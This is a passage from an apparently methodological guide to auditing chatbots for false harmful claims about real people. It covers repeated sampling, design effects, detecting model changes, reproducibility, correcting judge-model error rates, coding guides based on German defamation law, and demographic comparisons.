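| Wording | Ask about the same people in several wordings, and compare the differences with those between repeats of one wording |
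| Live search | Compare repeats that use one saved set of pages with repeats that search afresh |
| Model updates | Ask a fixed set of control questions throughout the audit |

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports a "noise floor" beside its results, which is how much the models' output changes when the prompt stays the same. It cites a study of a clinical AI agent that chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical runs. The figure ranged from 2.2% for decisions about intensive care to 17.9% for caution over controlled drugs, so a noise floor measured on one kind of question may not apply to another.

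Wording needs separate treatment because testing more people and repeating the questions more often don't reduce its effect. If three reasonable wordings give answer rates of 0.3%, 0.5% and 0.7%, an audit that uses only one of them can estimate that wording's rate very precisely and still mislead readers about what users see. The auditor should report all three rates.

### What ten answers about one person are worth

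Repeated answers about the same person tend to resemble each other, so ten of them contain less information than one answer about each of ten people. The within-person correlation, r, measures this resemblance. Let p be the answer rate, and let q be the chance that a second answer about a person contains a false harmful claim when the first one does. Then

r = (q − p) / (1 − p)

When accusations are rare, r is almost the same as q. In the earlier example of 1,000 people with ten answers each, 50 bad answers were about 12 people. Suppose those people had 7, 6, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3 and 2 bad answers. Pairing each bad answer with the nine other answers about the same person makes 450 pairs. In 180 of them the other answer is also bad, so q is 0.40 and r is about 0.4.

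The correlation determines how uncertain the answer rate is. Score each answer 1 if it contains a false harmful claim and 0 if it doesn't. One score has variance p(1 − p), and two scores for the same person have covariance r × p(1 − p). The total for a person with k answers includes k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, so its variance is

k × p(1 − p) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

If the n people are independent of each other, the variance of the grand total is n times as large. The answer rate is that total divided by nk, so its variance is the total's variance divided by (nk)²:

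Variance of the answer rate = p(1 − p)/(nk) × [1 + (k − 1)r]

Survey statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which is how far the estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance alone. The table applies the formula to 10,000 answers, with p = 0.5% and r = 0.4.

| People | Answers each | Design effect | Standard error (percentage points) |
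|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 50 | 20.6 | 0.32 |

An auditor who wrongly treated the ten answers about each of the 1,000 people as independent would report a standard error of 0.07 instead of 0.15, because the 10,000 answers are worth only about 2,200 independent ones. However many times the auditor asks about one person, the answers are never worth more than 1/r independent ones, or 2.5 in this example.

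Published correlations suggest that an r of 0.4 is plausible. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, had two models with web search answer difficult questions 64 times each. The correlation between repeated scores on the same question ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven models label the same items ten times each. On the part of their test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten labels gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent labels. Neither study measured accusations against people, so an auditor should estimate r from a pilot.

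It is easy to treat repeated answers as independent by mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a standard error that does this, although elsewhere in the paper they split the variance correctly. Related questions raise the same problem. Miller reports a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one that assumed independence.

With a fixed number of answers, asking about more people gives a more precise answer rate. The main drawback is the extra work, since someone may have to confirm a new person's town or employer, while another answer takes a few seconds to collect.

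### When only twelve people are affected

The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives 0.20% to 0.80% in the example. It assumes that chance errors follow a symmetrical bell curve (the normal approximation), which works well when many people contribute to the result. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual methods. Here, a cluster would be one person's answers. The example has 1,000 clusters, but only 12 contain anything other than zeros, and the estimate would change noticeably if the sample had missed two or three of those.

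A better method is to resample whole people, which is a form of bootstrapping. A program draws 1,000 people at random from the 1,000 in the audit, putting each one back after the draw, so some appear twice and others not at all. Each draw includes all ten answers about that person. The program calculates the answer rate, repeats the process thousands of times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. With the counts above, that range is roughly 0.23% to 0.82%.

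Drawing individual answers instead of people would break up the groups of similar answers and give an interval of about 0.4% to 0.6%, which is less than half as wide as it should be.

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most tests with many questions. The intervals of 0.20–0.80% and 0.23–0.82% differ little, but the normal approximation does worse with small groups. Suppose an audit asks ten times about each of 300 nurses and finds ten bad answers about one nurse and one each about two others. The answer rate is 0.4%, and the normal approximation gives an interval of about −0.3% to 1.1%, although a rate can't be negative. The bootstrap isn't reliable with three affected people either. The auditor can instead report the person rate, three in 300, with an exact binomial interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%.

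### Stable falsehoods and rare accidents

Asking the same question repeatedly is an inefficient way to estimate an overall rate, but it is the only way to learn about the risk to one person. If an accusation has a 2% chance of appearing in each answer about Jane Doe, the chance that it appears at least once in k answers is 1 − 0.98ᵏ. This is 18% for ten answers and 64% for 50, so if 50 employers, clients and neighbours each ask once, at least one of them will probably see it.

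Repeats also distinguish a stable falsehood about one person from a rare random error that could affect anyone. In the 1,000-person example, the 50 bad answers would concern only five people if they were all stable falsehoods that appeared every time, but about 49 people if they were all random errors. The company can investigate a stable falsehood by examining the person's name and the documents behind the claim, but fixing individual names would do almost nothing about random errors.

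In an early test of ChatGPT, a writer for the British magazine Prospect repeatedly asked for a biography of himself. The answers tended to include the same harmless error, a master's degree, usually from Harvard, though he has only a bachelor's degree. He also asked friends to try it, and virtually all their biographies included a spouse and two children, even for people who were single, so that error wasn't specific to any one person. An auditor should therefore record whether the same claim recurs, as well as how often a person gets any false claim, and should compare the results with those for invented names.

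Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that models repeat. For each question a model got wrong, they drew 15 more answers and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same thing as the original. On a set of science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If accusations follow the same pattern in current models, the overall share of answers containing false accusations could fall without any improvement for some of the people accused.

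Consistency is also poor evidence that a claim is true. A standard method that flags varying answers as doubtful did no better than guessing on most of the self-consistent errors. Asking a different model is more informative. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Because models often make different errors, an audit that finds no claims about someone in one chatbot doesn't show that other chatbots are safe for that person.

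A two-stage design lets an auditor cover many people and also test whether false claims recur. The auditor first asks twice about each of 5,000 people and calculates the answer rate from those 10,000 answers, then asks 50 more times about everyone with a false harmful claim and about a random sample of the others. If the claim returns in 30 of the 50 new answers, it is stable. If it never returns, its chance per answer is probably below about 6%, by the rule of three. The new answers should not count toward the answer rate, because the auditor chose most of these people for their bad results.

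### When the model changes during the audit

A system can change even when the model's version name stays the same. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes faults in Anthropic's servers that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) adds that one of the faults also affected Opus 3, an older model that an auditor might have expected to be stable. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

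Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to detect such changes. They look for prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable first token of the answer. At temperature zero, the unchanged model sometimes produces one and sometimes the other. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so only one appears. The researchers collected 50 answers to each of up to five such prompts, then sent each prompt three times a day for 23 days. Of the 53 services they monitored, eight changed and stayed changed for at least four days.

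The public changelog of the hosting company Together AI confirms that one of these changes occurred because the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model. An auditor who recorded only the model name in the request would have attributed the new model's answers to the old one. The monitored services were mostly inexpensive, so the big consumer chatbots may change at a different rate. The method also needs access to the temperature setting and the first token, which consumer apps usually don't offer.

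### Testing whether two samples come from the same model

A more general test needs only text. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts. For an auditor, these could be answers to control questions from the first and last weeks of data collection. The similarity of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same character. The test averages this over pairs of answers within sample A, pairs within sample B, and pairs with one answer from each, then calculates

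D = S(A,A) + S(B,B) − 2 × S(A,B)

If one model produced both samples, answers from different samples should be about as similar as answers from the same sample, so D should be close to zero. To test whether D is larger than chance would explain, a program repeatedly mixes the answers to each prompt, divides them at random into two new samples and recalculates D. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a D as large as the real one, the auditor can conclude that the system has probably changed.

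In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, a version of this test that compared tokens detected a typical alteration 77% of the time. The alterations included compressing the model to save money and adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per test. Eleven produced text that differed detectably from that of Meta's published models.

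To check whether a model has changed, *KBF* (2026) uses questions about obscure facts that the original model answers consistently, even if wrongly. In its experiments, the original model repeated its recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44% to 79% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses providers that secretly use a different model for only some requests. Its prompts resemble ordinary traffic, so the provider can't easily recognise the test.

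None of these tests shows whether the rate of accusations has changed. Gao and colleagues trained a model further on computer code and could then detect a difference in how it continued Wikipedia articles, so an alarm may reflect a change unrelated to claims about people. A new filter on one person's name would probably leave the answers to control questions unchanged. The auditor should therefore also repeat the questions about some of the audited people. Control questions are still useful as an alarm because every answer contributes to the comparison, while accusations may be too rare to reveal a change.

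*You've Changed* (2025), which tests for model changes by comparing features of the text, points out that a model can change while someone is still collecting the sample. If the control questions show a change halfway through, the auditor should report the answers from before and after it separately. If the auditor asked the questions in random order, each half will still include people from every group.

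### What another team can reproduce

A second team that repeats the audit usually can't expect the same answers. In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026), seven models chose between invented doctors, and the researchers repeated the choices five times. A model's most common choice recurred in 73% to 99% of the repetitions, depending on the model. Free text varies much more than a choice from a list, so a journalist who asks once and sees no accusation hasn't refuted an audit that found an accusation in 5% of answers.

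The second team can reproduce the distribution of answers, such as the answer rate and how often each claim appears. The variance formula gives how closely the two teams' results should agree. If the second team draws a new list of 1,000 people from the same frame, with ten answers each, its answer rate should fall within about 0.42 percentage points of the original in 95% of cases. If it asks about the same 1,000 people, that distance shrinks to about 0.15 points, because differences between people no longer add to the error. Both figures use the normal approximation and assume the model hasn't changed. If the first team found a rate of 0.5% and the second found 0.8%, the difference would be unremarkable with new people, but with the same people it would suggest a change in the system or the method.

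An auditor can reproduce transcripts exactly with an open model if they control the server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software with a deterministic mode. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs and the deterministic mode produced one.

The saved answers may be all that remains of a closed model. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) studied 44,782 stories that language models wrote between May and July 2026. It calls its published dataset "the definitive artifact" because the online models have since changed. An audit of accusations against real people needs similarly complete records.

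| What to record | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|
| Provider, exact model version, and whether the auditor used the app or the API | To query the same system, if it still exists |
| Date, time and order of every question | To find answers from before and after a change |
| Temperature, system prompt, length limit, memory, language and location | To recreate the conditions |
| The exact question and the person's number on the list | To ask the same thing about the same person |
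| The full answer, including refusals and error messages | To label the answers again |
| The text of any pages that the chatbot retrieved | To separate search errors from the model's own |
| Answers to the control questions | To test whether the model has changed |

### Full Fact's repeated checks

Since February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, have been putting neutral questions about false claims to several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT before publishing articles about those claims. They ask the same questions again after the articles appear. In the first five months they identified 39 major errors, mostly about images, videos and news events rather than accusations against individuals.

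Some errors disappeared after publication. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a Ryanair plane window corrected itself, but two Gemini models continued to treat an AI-generated image of Earth as real. Grok first attributed an invented remark about the UK to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It later corrected that error but said he wasn't the mayor.

The checks show that an error can persist after a correction is online, but they can't show how much the articles helped. If a chatbot has a 50% chance of error each time, a wrong answer followed by a right one will occur a quarter of the time even if nothing has changed. The evidence that an article helped is better when the chatbot cited Full Fact's article in its corrected answer. Collecting ten answers before publication and ten after would make the comparison much stronger. Full Fact also doesn't give the total number of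 questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from the 39 errors.

The companies' responses show why the exact system matters. Google objected that Full Fact's test used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel, and said that its website consistently debunked the same claims when Google retested them. The retest came later and used a different product, so it doesn't refute the original results. OpenAI objected that the API isn't the typical ChatGPT experience. Full Fact named the three Gemini versions it tested but didn't specify which ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 models it used, so those results are harder to repeat.

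### Significant results that depend on the judge

Even a statistically significant result may not hold when a different judge model labels the answers. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models answer questions from simulated mental health patients. They varied the patients' gender, race and writing style, and used several judge models to label the answers. Writing style made the most difference, while gender and race had no significant effect on the treatment advice.

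The judges' labels sometimes led to opposite conclusions about the same text. One label recorded whether an answer told the patient to seek medical care. With OLMo as the judge, this advice was more common when the patient's message lacked details. With Qwen, it was less common, and both differences were statistically significant. A significance test can't show which judge is right, because it assumes that the labels are correct.

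Simple agreement between judges can hide this problem. On another label, which marks advice to get a lab test or see a specialist, Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6% of answers because both almost always labelled them "no". Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.000 for these two judges and averaged 0.118 over all the comparisons.

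Accusations are rare too, so the same thing could happen in an audit. If two judges each flag 100 of 10,000 answers but never flag the same one, they agree on 98% of the answers but on none of the accusations. Running one judge ten times won't reveal this, because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes. Liu and colleagues recommend using several judge models and publishing how well they agree. An auditor can then recalculate every main result with each judge's labels. If only one judge finds more accusations against doctors than against lawyers, the difference may come from the judge rather than the chatbot.

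## Checking claims and labelling answers at scale

Judge models will disagree about an answer if their instructions don't settle what makes a claim harmful or false. An auditor needs a written procedure that a person can follow, both to label answers and to measure how often a judge model gets them wrong. Take this invented answer:

"Jane Doe is a nurse in Leeds. Her regulator suspended her in 2018. A court convicted her of theft in 2020, and the regulator struck her off a year later. A care home had once dismissed her for hitting a patient."

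The coder, who labels the answer, splits it into single factual claims and sets aside any that wouldn't lower Doe's standing. For each remaining claim, the coder decides who it is about, looks for evidence and chooses one of four labels.

| Claim about Jane Doe, the Leeds nurse | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse in Leeds | Not needed, because the claim is harmless | None |
| Her regulator suspended her in 2018 | The regulator's published decisions include the suspension | True |
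| A court convicted her of theft in 2020 | The court file gives another Jane Doe's birth date | True of a namesake |
| Her regulator struck her off in 2021 | The register shows an unbroken licence | False |
| A care home dismissed her for hitting a patient | The search finds nothing either way | Unsupported |

The claims of theft and striking-off both count as false and harmful, so this answer adds one to the numerator of the answer rate. The claim about the care home belongs in a separate column.

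### Splitting an answer without changing it

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) sets out tests for how well a text has been split into claims. Under one test, each claim must follow from the original text, so "a colleague accused Doe of theft" can't become "Doe stole". Under another, each claim must make sense alone and keep the meaning it had in context. "The court convicted her a year later" fails this test because it doesn't identify the woman or the year.

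*TriQua* (2026) compared automatic methods for splitting text into claims. VeriScore produced the most self-contained claims, but also more claims that didn't follow from the text. A likely reason is that filling in missing context creates chances to add something wrong.

The most important context in an audit is the detail that identifies the person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* describes how to make models write biographies that combine true claims about different people with the same name, so that no one fits the whole biography. A checker who receives only "a court sentenced Battle to eighteen years" will find Jeffrey Leon Battle's sentence and mark the claim true. The claim taken from the answer therefore has to include the answer's description of this Battle as an aerospace educator.

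### Why a clean record is hard to prove

A specific accusation is easier to refute than a vague one. "A Leeds court convicted her of theft in 2020" gives the coder a place and a year to check, while "she has a criminal past" could refer to any court in any decade.

Even a specific search can miss relevant records. In the United States, PACER, the online system for federal court records, leaves out the state courts that handle most criminal cases. Germany has a central register of convictions but doesn't open it to the public, and courts in many places can seal old records. A search by name may also bring up somebody else's record, so the coder should match a birth date or address before accepting any record as proof.

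Professional registers can settle more claims, because they normally show who holds a licence and many include disciplinary decisions. That is enough to refute a claim that a regulator struck someone off last month. Employers rarely publish dismissals, so many claims that someone was dismissed will be labelled unsupported. Sometimes an unrelated fact settles a claim, such as when a woman said to have spent 2019 in prison was teaching classes throughout that year.

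The sources a chatbot cites also need checking, but a fake source doesn't by itself show that a claim is false, since a model can attach an invented source to a real event. For example, the *Washington Post* article that ChatGPT cited against Jonathan Turley doesn't exist, so the citation is false, but the accusation has to be checked separately.

Volunteers, unlike strangers, can help by requesting their own criminal records. A German resident, for example, can obtain an official certificate, although it omits some minor convictions.

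For everyone else, the auditor can test how strongly a failed search suggests that an accusation is false. Suppose the coders try their search on people with known convictions and find 80% of those convictions. They then audit 100 accusations, five of which are true. They confirm four and miss one, leaving 96 accusations without evidence, of which 95 are false. But if 40 of the 100 accusations are true, they confirm 32 and miss eight. Then eight of the 68 accusations without evidence, or about 12%, are true.

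Auditors can use the number of confirmed accusations to judge which situation is more likely. If the search finds 80% of real convictions, it misses about one for every four it confirms. This estimate of missed convictions is probably too low if the 80% was measured on convictions reported in the news, because minor convictions are harder to find.

Reporting unsupported claims separately from false ones gives readers a range for the error rate. If 20 answers in 10,000 contain a claim that the evidence refutes, and another 30 contain unsupported claims but no refuted ones, the share of answers with a false claim is between 0.2% and 0.5%. Counting all 50 as false would mean assuming, without proof, that the people accused are innocent, while counting only the 20 would leave out many fabrications, since these often concern events that no record could confirm or refute.

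### A legal test as a coding guide

One task in GermEval 2026, a competition for software that analyses German text, was to decide whether tweets from a right-wing extremist network met the standard for insult or defamation in sections 185 to 187 of the German Criminal Code. The labels follow a test that replaces one difficult legal judgement with up to six yes-or-no questions, set out in *From legal to technical concept* (Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch, 2019).

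| Question about the post | Result under the German test | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Does it target a living person or a specific group? | If not, not punishable | Keep, but require an identifiable person |
| Is it disparaging? | If not, not punishable | Keep, and add the severity level |
| Is it an opinion, not a factual claim? | If it is a factual claim, stop | Reverse: drop opinions and check factual claims |
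| Is it an insult meant only to defame? | If so, punishable | Leave out |
| Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? | If so, usually not punishable | Leave out |
| Is it criticism meant mainly to offend? | If so, usually punishable | Leave out |

The German test goes no further when it reaches a factual claim, because a court would need evidence from outside the post to decide whether the claim is true. The next step in an audit is to check whom the claim concerns and what the records show.

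Separate questions also show where two coders disagree. One may think "she left the firm suddenly" is harmless while the other reads it as a hint of misconduct, and a single label of "harmful" or "not harmful" would not show why they disagreed. Zufall and colleagues found that people without legal training gave labels that were reliable enough compared with an expert's, but were more lenient about what counts as disparaging. A coding guide should therefore include many borderline examples for the question of whether a statement is disparaging.

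German law also makes a distinction similar to the one between "unsupported" and "false". Section 186 covers disparaging factual claims whose truth nobody can establish, and section 187 covers claims that the speaker knows to be false. The match isn't exact, since an audit doesn't assess what anyone knew.

### Where the automated classifiers fell short

In *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026) tested four open models on 3,263 labelled tweets, about 13% of which met the legal standard. They measured precision, the share of flags that are correct, and recall, another name for sensitivity. The best model without further training, a version of Google's Gemma 4, had a recall of 74% and a precision of 44.5%. In their best configurations, the four models missed 26% to 57% of the tweets that met the standard.

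Spelling out the legal steps usually helped. The main score averages performance on relevant and irrelevant tweets, with 1 as perfect. Across the four models, it rose from 0.53 with only the titles of the laws to 0.59 with a separate prompt for each step. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.44 with the titles alone and 0.72 with separate steps and labelled examples. In one configuration without examples, Gemma returned a request for more information 648 times, because many tweets didn't make clear whom they were about. An audit would have the same problem if claims were badly split.

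Training on the labelled tweets changed the kinds of mistakes the models made. A smaller Gemma model reached 70% precision after training, but only 43% recall. *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026) describes the winning entry, which combined the votes of nine trained models chosen partly because they made different mistakes. It scored 0.83 on the competition's hidden test, compared with 0.74 for the best entry from Gnadt and colleagues.

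An audit can reuse the questions but not the classifiers. Gnadt and colleagues' prompts treat a tweet that mainly makes a factual claim as irrelevant, so a model that followed them correctly would ignore an invented conviction. The rate of false accusations is also much lower than 13%. If only 0.5% of the tweets were relevant and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of the Gemma model's flags would be correct.

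### MonperrusBench: one man checks his own biography

Martin Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, avoided having to find evidence by asking models about himself. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), dated 2 February 2026, he sent the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models through their APIs, with the temperature set to zero where possible. He read every answer and counted the factual errors.

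The results table lists 33 models, although the abstract gives 29. Thirteen made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b made the most errors, at least ten, followed by Grok 4 with nine and Kimi K2 with eight. Newer models weren't always better, since GPT-5.1 made two errors and Gemini 3 Pro made four.

Models gave Monperrus the wrong birth year, doctoral supervisor and universities, and credited him with other people's software. Several listed a prestigious European research grant he never received. None of the examples he gives is an accusation, so the study measures general reliability, not the rate of false harmful claims.

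Monperrus also tested whether five models could do the checking. He gave each judge a biography and a list of all the errors he had found across the models, and asked which of those errors appeared in the text.

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | Errors in its own biography of Monperrus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.7% | 87.5% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.7% | 92.0% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.7% | 87.5% | 0 |
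| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.3% | 57.0% | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 25.4% | 34.0% | 0 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the most precise of the five judges, but it was also the only one that made errors in the biography it wrote. An auditor therefore can't choose a judge by how well it answers questions about people.

The judges only had to match text to a list of known errors. This is much easier than an audit, because an auditor doesn't know in advance what a chatbot will invent. Monperrus notes that this method can't detect an error that isn't on the list. Even with the list, about a third of GPT-5.2's flags were wrong.

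The finding that 13 models made no errors is also weak evidence about any one of them, because each model answered one prompt once. A model that makes a mistake in half of its answers would have an even chance of making none in this test. Answer length matters too, since GPT-5 nano gave the shortest answer and made no errors, while gpt-oss-20b gave the longest, about eight times as long, and made the most. The test also covered only one person, Monperrus, whose research career has left more text online than most people have. He knows of nobody else with his name, which makes the answers easier to check but means the test can't show whether models confuse people who share a name.

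*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) makes a larger comparison, using biographies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote of 524 computer scientists. It checks whether each biography is consistent with a set of facts collected about the person. This works for detecting a wrong employer, but an invented criminal conviction might not contradict any fact in the set.

### When most flags are wrong

A judge can label nearly every answer correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often a chatbot makes false harmful claims. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers, and 50 of them (0.5%) contain such a claim. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% would correctly flag about 45 of those 50 answers, but would also wrongly flag about 100 of the others. The estimated rate would be about 1.45%, nearly three times the true rate.

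| | Answers | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| With a false harmful claim | 50 | 45 |
| Clean | 9,950 | 99.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 144.5 |

The judge's flags give a rate of 1.4%, nearly three times the true one, and only 45 of the 144.5 flags (31%) are correct. This happens because there are so many clean answers that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces more flags than there are real cases.

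Improving specificity therefore helps far more than improving sensitivity. If the judge caught every real case, the estimate would be 1.5%, slightly further from the truth. With the original sensitivity and a specificity of 99.9%, the estimate would be 0.55%. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, which describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to banned content. Their team writes its judge's prompts mainly to reduce false alarms, while keeping recall above a set level.

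If the auditor knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Let t be the true answer rate and f the share of answers the judge flags. The flags consist of real cases caught and clean answers flagged by mistake:

f = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms with t gives

f = t × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + 1 − specificity

and solving for t gives

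t = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, f is 0.01445, so

t = (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005

which is the true rate of 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to judge models in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*.

### Why the correction can fail

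The auditor has to estimate specificity by having people check some clean answers. Suppose they check 300 and count how many the judge flagged by mistake. If the true specificity is 99%, they should expect three, but they could easily get one or five by chance.

| Mistaken flags among 300 clean answers | Estimated specificity | Corrected answer rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 1.24% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 0.87% |
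| 3 | 99.0% | 0.50% |
| 4 | 98.7% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 98.3% | −0.25% |

Nearly two in five such samples would contain at most one mistaken flag or at least five. The auditor would then report either more than double the true rate or an impossible negative rate.

A coronavirus study shows how much uncertainty about a test's error rates can matter. In April 2020, researchers tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies, and 50 tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for differences between the sample and the county, they estimated that between 2.5% and 4.2% of residents had had the virus. Their evidence on false positives included 401 samples known to be negative, two of which had tested positive. Gelman and Carpenter (2020) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, allowing for uncertainty in both the false positive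 and false negative rates. Without adjusting for the sample's make-up, they got a range from 0% to 1.8%. With two errors in 401 samples, the false positive rate could have been high enough to account for nearly all 50 positives.

Lee and colleagues give a variance that includes this uncertainty. If the judge labels n answers, and people check m₀ clean and m₁ harmful ones to measure its errors, then

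Variance of t = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + t² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)²

With 10,000 answers labelled by the judge, 300 clean answers and 50 harmful ones, the standard error is 0.66 percentage points, which is larger than the rate itself. About 96% of the variance comes from the specificity term. (The formula treats answers as independent, so repeated answers about the same people would widen the error further.)

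In this example, the auditor would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. If people labelled 350 random answers, the estimated rate would have a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human labels alone. At a true rate of 0.5% and a sensitivity of 90%, the judge's specificity would have to exceed about 99.65%, even if it could label unlimited answers. They tested seven judges on one set of chatbot comparisons, and none met the condition for that task.

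Reusing one set of judge error rates for several chatbots is also risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had a Mistral model judge answers to biology questions from two other models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Applying the judge's error rates for one model's answers to both models made the more accurate model look worse, with high apparent confidence. The same could happen with groups of people. Accurate answers about court reporters often mention other people's crimes, so a judge may raise more false alarms about them than about dentists. An auditor who compares groups should measure the judge's errors separately for each.

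### People check the flags and a sample of the rest

A judge is safer to use when it only flags answers and people make the final decisions. They check every flagged answer, which removes the false alarms without estimating the judge's specificity. They also check a random sample of the unflagged answers to estimate how many it should have flagged.

In the example, the judge flags about 145 of the 10,000 answers, and the coders confirm 45. They then check 1,000 of the other 9,855. If they find one false harmful claim, it represents about ten among the unflagged answers, so the estimate is 55 in 10,000, or 0.55%. If they find none, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 30 missed claims, so the rate for these 10,000 answers lies between 0.45% and 0.75%.

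This takes 1,145 checks instead of 10,000. If the answers are independent, the standard error is about 0.10 points, compared with 0.21 for 1,145 answers chosen at random without a judge. The flags add less research than their number suggests, because several answers about one person often repeat the same accusation and the coders need to look for evidence only once.

The auditor can improve the sample by drawing more heavily from answers that look risky, such as those that mention courts or that a second judge flagged. The auditor must then weight each answer in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found that a similar method raised the share of violations in their samples six- to elevenfold. In their simulation, moderate weighting toward risky items made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than sampling by views alone, but extreme weighting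 made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. The risk scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which sorts outputs by the confidence that models report, points out that even badly calibrated scores help if they separate outputs with different error rates.

The coders should receive the flagged and unflagged answers mixed, without the judge's labels, which might influence them. When a coder and the judge disagree, a second person should review the answer before anyone records the judge as wrong. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) reviewed 25 apparent false alarms in a test where researchers had induced models to repeat certain false claims. None was clearly a false alarm. The judge had found a different error in 22 cases, the original label was wrong in two, and one remained unclear.

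Human coders also make mistakes, so at least two should label the same answers independently. Suppose that, of the 145 flagged answers, both coders find a false harmful claim in 40, both find none in 90, and they disagree about 15. They agree on 90% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa is 0.77. The auditor should publish both figures, the agreement on each question in the coding guide, and the rule for settling disagreements. Better examples in the guide may resolve disagreements about whether a claim is harmful, but coders need more evidence to settle whether a court record belongs to the right Jane Doe.

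This check is hard to add afterwards. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compared an AI-written autobiography with records of the person's life. In the original audit, a language model assigned all 366 verdicts, with no second rater. A model from a different family later relabelled a sample of 60 days without seeing the first verdicts, but according to the paper, nobody can now measure whether the first model's standards drifted during the work. Having two coders label some of the same answers at the beginning, middle and end of an audit would reveal such drift in time to correct it.

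## Comparing demographic groups

Suppose an audit finds false harmful claims about 2% of the women on its list and 1% of the men. A regulator may want to know whether women in general suffer more of these claims than men, which requires a sample of real people. An engineer at the company may want to know whether a woman's name by itself makes the model more likely to produce such a claim. That requires a name-swap test, which changes only the name in a prompt.

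The two answers can differ. A model could give the same responses to male and female names in an experiment and still generate accusations against real men more often, because more men appear in the crime reports it was trained on. A name could also have a large effect in an experiment but add little to the overall gap because few people have it.

A name-swap test, such as replacing "Emily" with "Lakisha" in a description of a real accountant, isolates the effect of the name. But the new description usually doesn't fit any real person. The auditor can compare how often the model makes accusations under each name but can't check whether the accusations are true, so the test doesn't measure the rate of false harmful claims.

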